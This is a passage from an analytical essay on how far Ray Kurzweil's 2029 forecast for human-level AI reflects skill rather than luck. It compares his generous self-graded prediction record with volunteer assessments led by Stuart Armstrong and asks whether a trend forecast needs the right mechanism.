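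The 0.1 for luck depends on how close a forecast must be to count as accurate. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) recalls a film he made in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". Allowing four years either way gives a nine-year window. If human-level AI could have arrived at any time in a ninety-year period, a random guess would have a 10% chance of being that close. If only thirty years were plausible, the chance would be 30%.

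| What changes | Whole model | Computing trend only | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 57% | 29% |
| A lucky date has a 0.3 chance | 9% | 36% | 55% |
| The starting probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80% | 10% | 39% | 52% |
| The starting probabilities are equal | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| The whole model gives the route a 0.5 chance of failing | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| We use the loose reading of the route | 40% | 40% | 20% |
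| The date turns out wrong | 3% | 13% | 84% |

Changing one input that nobody can measure reverses the choice between the trend and luck. The whole model does poorly in every row that counts the route as a failure. The loose reading doesn't help it, because nearly any learning system would have met that standard. Success on that reading was therefore about equally likely under all three explanations, so it doesn't change the probabilities already calculated from the date.

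In the last row, "luck" means only that Kurzweil had no useful insight into the timing. The outcome in that row is still possible because the date is unresolved. If we take the 85% from Barnett's Metaculus question about the Kapor bet as the chance that the date holds, and weight the first and last rows accordingly, the average is about 13% for the whole model, 50% for the trend and 37% for luck. Using Kurzweil's broader definition of human level could easily make the result less favourable.

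### How many people were guessing?

The example treats Kurzweil as one forecaster with one date. If twenty people each have a 10% chance of getting close by luck, and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone who searched old forecasts in 2029 for the best one would probably find a date that was close even if nobody had known anything. The same problem arises when one person makes hundreds of predictions and highlights the successful ones.

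Kurzweil has a fairly good answer to this, because nobody had to search for his forecast afterwards, either among other forecasters' predictions or in his own long list. He published the date in 1999, bet on it in 2002, and in 2010 called it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". Critics were attacking it long before anyone could know how it would turn out.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 was less unusual than he sometimes suggests. In 2006, organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College asked AI experts there when a computer would pass the Turing test. Kurzweil reports that the most popular answers were 25 and 50 years away, or about 2031 and 2056, so many of the experts chose a date within a couple of years of his. They may simply have liked round numbers, but with so many people guessing dates near 2030, a lucky guess in that range was not very unlikely.

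In his 2024 book, Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast for human-level AI was around 2060. Forecasters on Metaculus predicted dates in the 2040s and 2050s until recent progress changed their minds, and by May 2022 they agreed with him on 2029. He deserves more credit for that date than they do, because he chose it 23 years earlier, without having seen a large language model.

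Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is not good evidence that everyone's dates for AI are guesses. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to mistakes in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with the correction.

### How good is Kurzweil's wider record?

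A longer record should help distinguish skill from luck, and Kurzweil has one. His 1999 book described life in 2009 in detail. In 2010 he divided that description into 147 predictions and marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups made up 86% of the total. He had earlier scored a list of 108 predictions from the same book, marking 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% together. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which reported those figures, called scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise".

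Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He also marked correct his prediction that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, partly because people carried phones in their pockets. It is fair to call a phone a computer, but few readers in 1999 would have described a phone in a pocket as embedded in clothing.

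For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers assess Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. A companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, explains the method. Armstrong divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in a different random order. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, producing 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. They allowed Kurzweil until 2011 and did not penalise him for obvious predictions, but they gave him no benefit of the doubt where his wording was ambiguous. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

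A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, chose which statements to assess and judged them more harshly than the first group. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's predictions for 2019. He called for volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, and 34 people sent in assessments.

| Who marked | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
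|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier list | 108 for 2009 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | About 25% | About 65% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. He argued that getting even 30% right beats chance, because the predictions were not yes-or-no questions. A prediction that computers will have a particular shape, size and use can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right.

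Kurzweil is not the only forecaster who looks better when he marks his own work. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reviewed a set of forecasts from the 1990s and reported that 66% were correct and 22% essentially correct. The 88% total is very close to Kurzweil's, which suggests that much of the gap between his marks and the volunteers' comes from self-assessment in general.

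The volunteers' percentages also have problems. One pair of statements said that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit even though the interesting part of the prediction had failed. Many of his predictions also depend on one another. If computing gets cheaper, several statements about laptops and supercomputers may come true together, so a long list of successes can reflect only one insight. No one asked other forecasters in 1999 to predict the same things, so we can't tell how much better or worse they would have done.

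The pattern of Kurzweil's errors is more useful than the totals. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that he tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, and that his predictions about software were generally much better. For example, real-time captions and translation apps became good enough for ordinary conversation only shortly before 2019, the year he had predicted. He had also expected neural networks and genetic algorithms to be in wide use by then. He was right about the networks and deserves some credit for predicting that method, although he expected brain research to improve their design.

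This was only one reader's impression, but it fits the forecast for human-level AI. AI capabilities have kept up with Kurzweil's dates much better than brain scanners, nanobots or the $1,000 computer have. That record gives us some reason to trust his dates for software, but much less for his predictions about devices and biology.

### Does a trend forecast need the right mechanism?

Kurzweil could reply that he never had to get the mechanism right. In 2010 he wrote that nobody can predict which project, company or technical standard will succeed, but that the overall price and capacity of information technology are remarkably predictable. Someone who extended that trend in 1950 without foreseeing the integrated circuit would still have made a good forecast. By this argument, deep learning replaced brain research just as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the date should get full credit.

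Kurzweil's chess forecast supports scoring the date separately from the method. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. People generally count that forecast as correct even though Deep Blue didn't think like a grandmaster.

But chess programs existed in the 1980s and were steadily improving, so a forecaster could extend their progress. In 2005 there was no comparable record for general intelligence, and Kurzweil had to explain why the software would be ready on time. As AI Impacts notes, he wrote on page 126 of his book that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient". He called understanding "the software of intelligence" even more critical, and said the purpose of reverse-engineering the brain was to gain that understanding.

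Kurzweil gave the same answer to critics who thought that software was not keeping up with hardware. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reproduces a passage in which he conceded that software improves more slowly than hardware, but said that its progress was also accelerating. He said there was "an effective game plan" for matching human intelligence, which was to reverse-engineer the brain. Without that plan, he would still have had his general argument that software improves, but little reason to expect human-level software by 2029 instead of 2049.

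The comparison with vacuum tubes also conflicts with Kurzweil's own account. In 2010 he listed "the understanding of the genome and the brain", alongside computing and the internet, among the technologies that his law of accelerating returns covers. On this view, understanding the brain was one of the exponential trends, not a replaceable technology like the vacuum tube. Progress on it fell far behind his schedule, so the defence works better for his forecast about computing than for his forecast about software.

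If human-level AI arrives in 2029, the computing trend won't fully explain the timing either, because computing became cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil had predicted, and AI companies made up much of the difference by spending more. The date will mainly support the claim that developers with enough computing power would find some way to write the software by about then, which is narrower than the claim he made in 2005.
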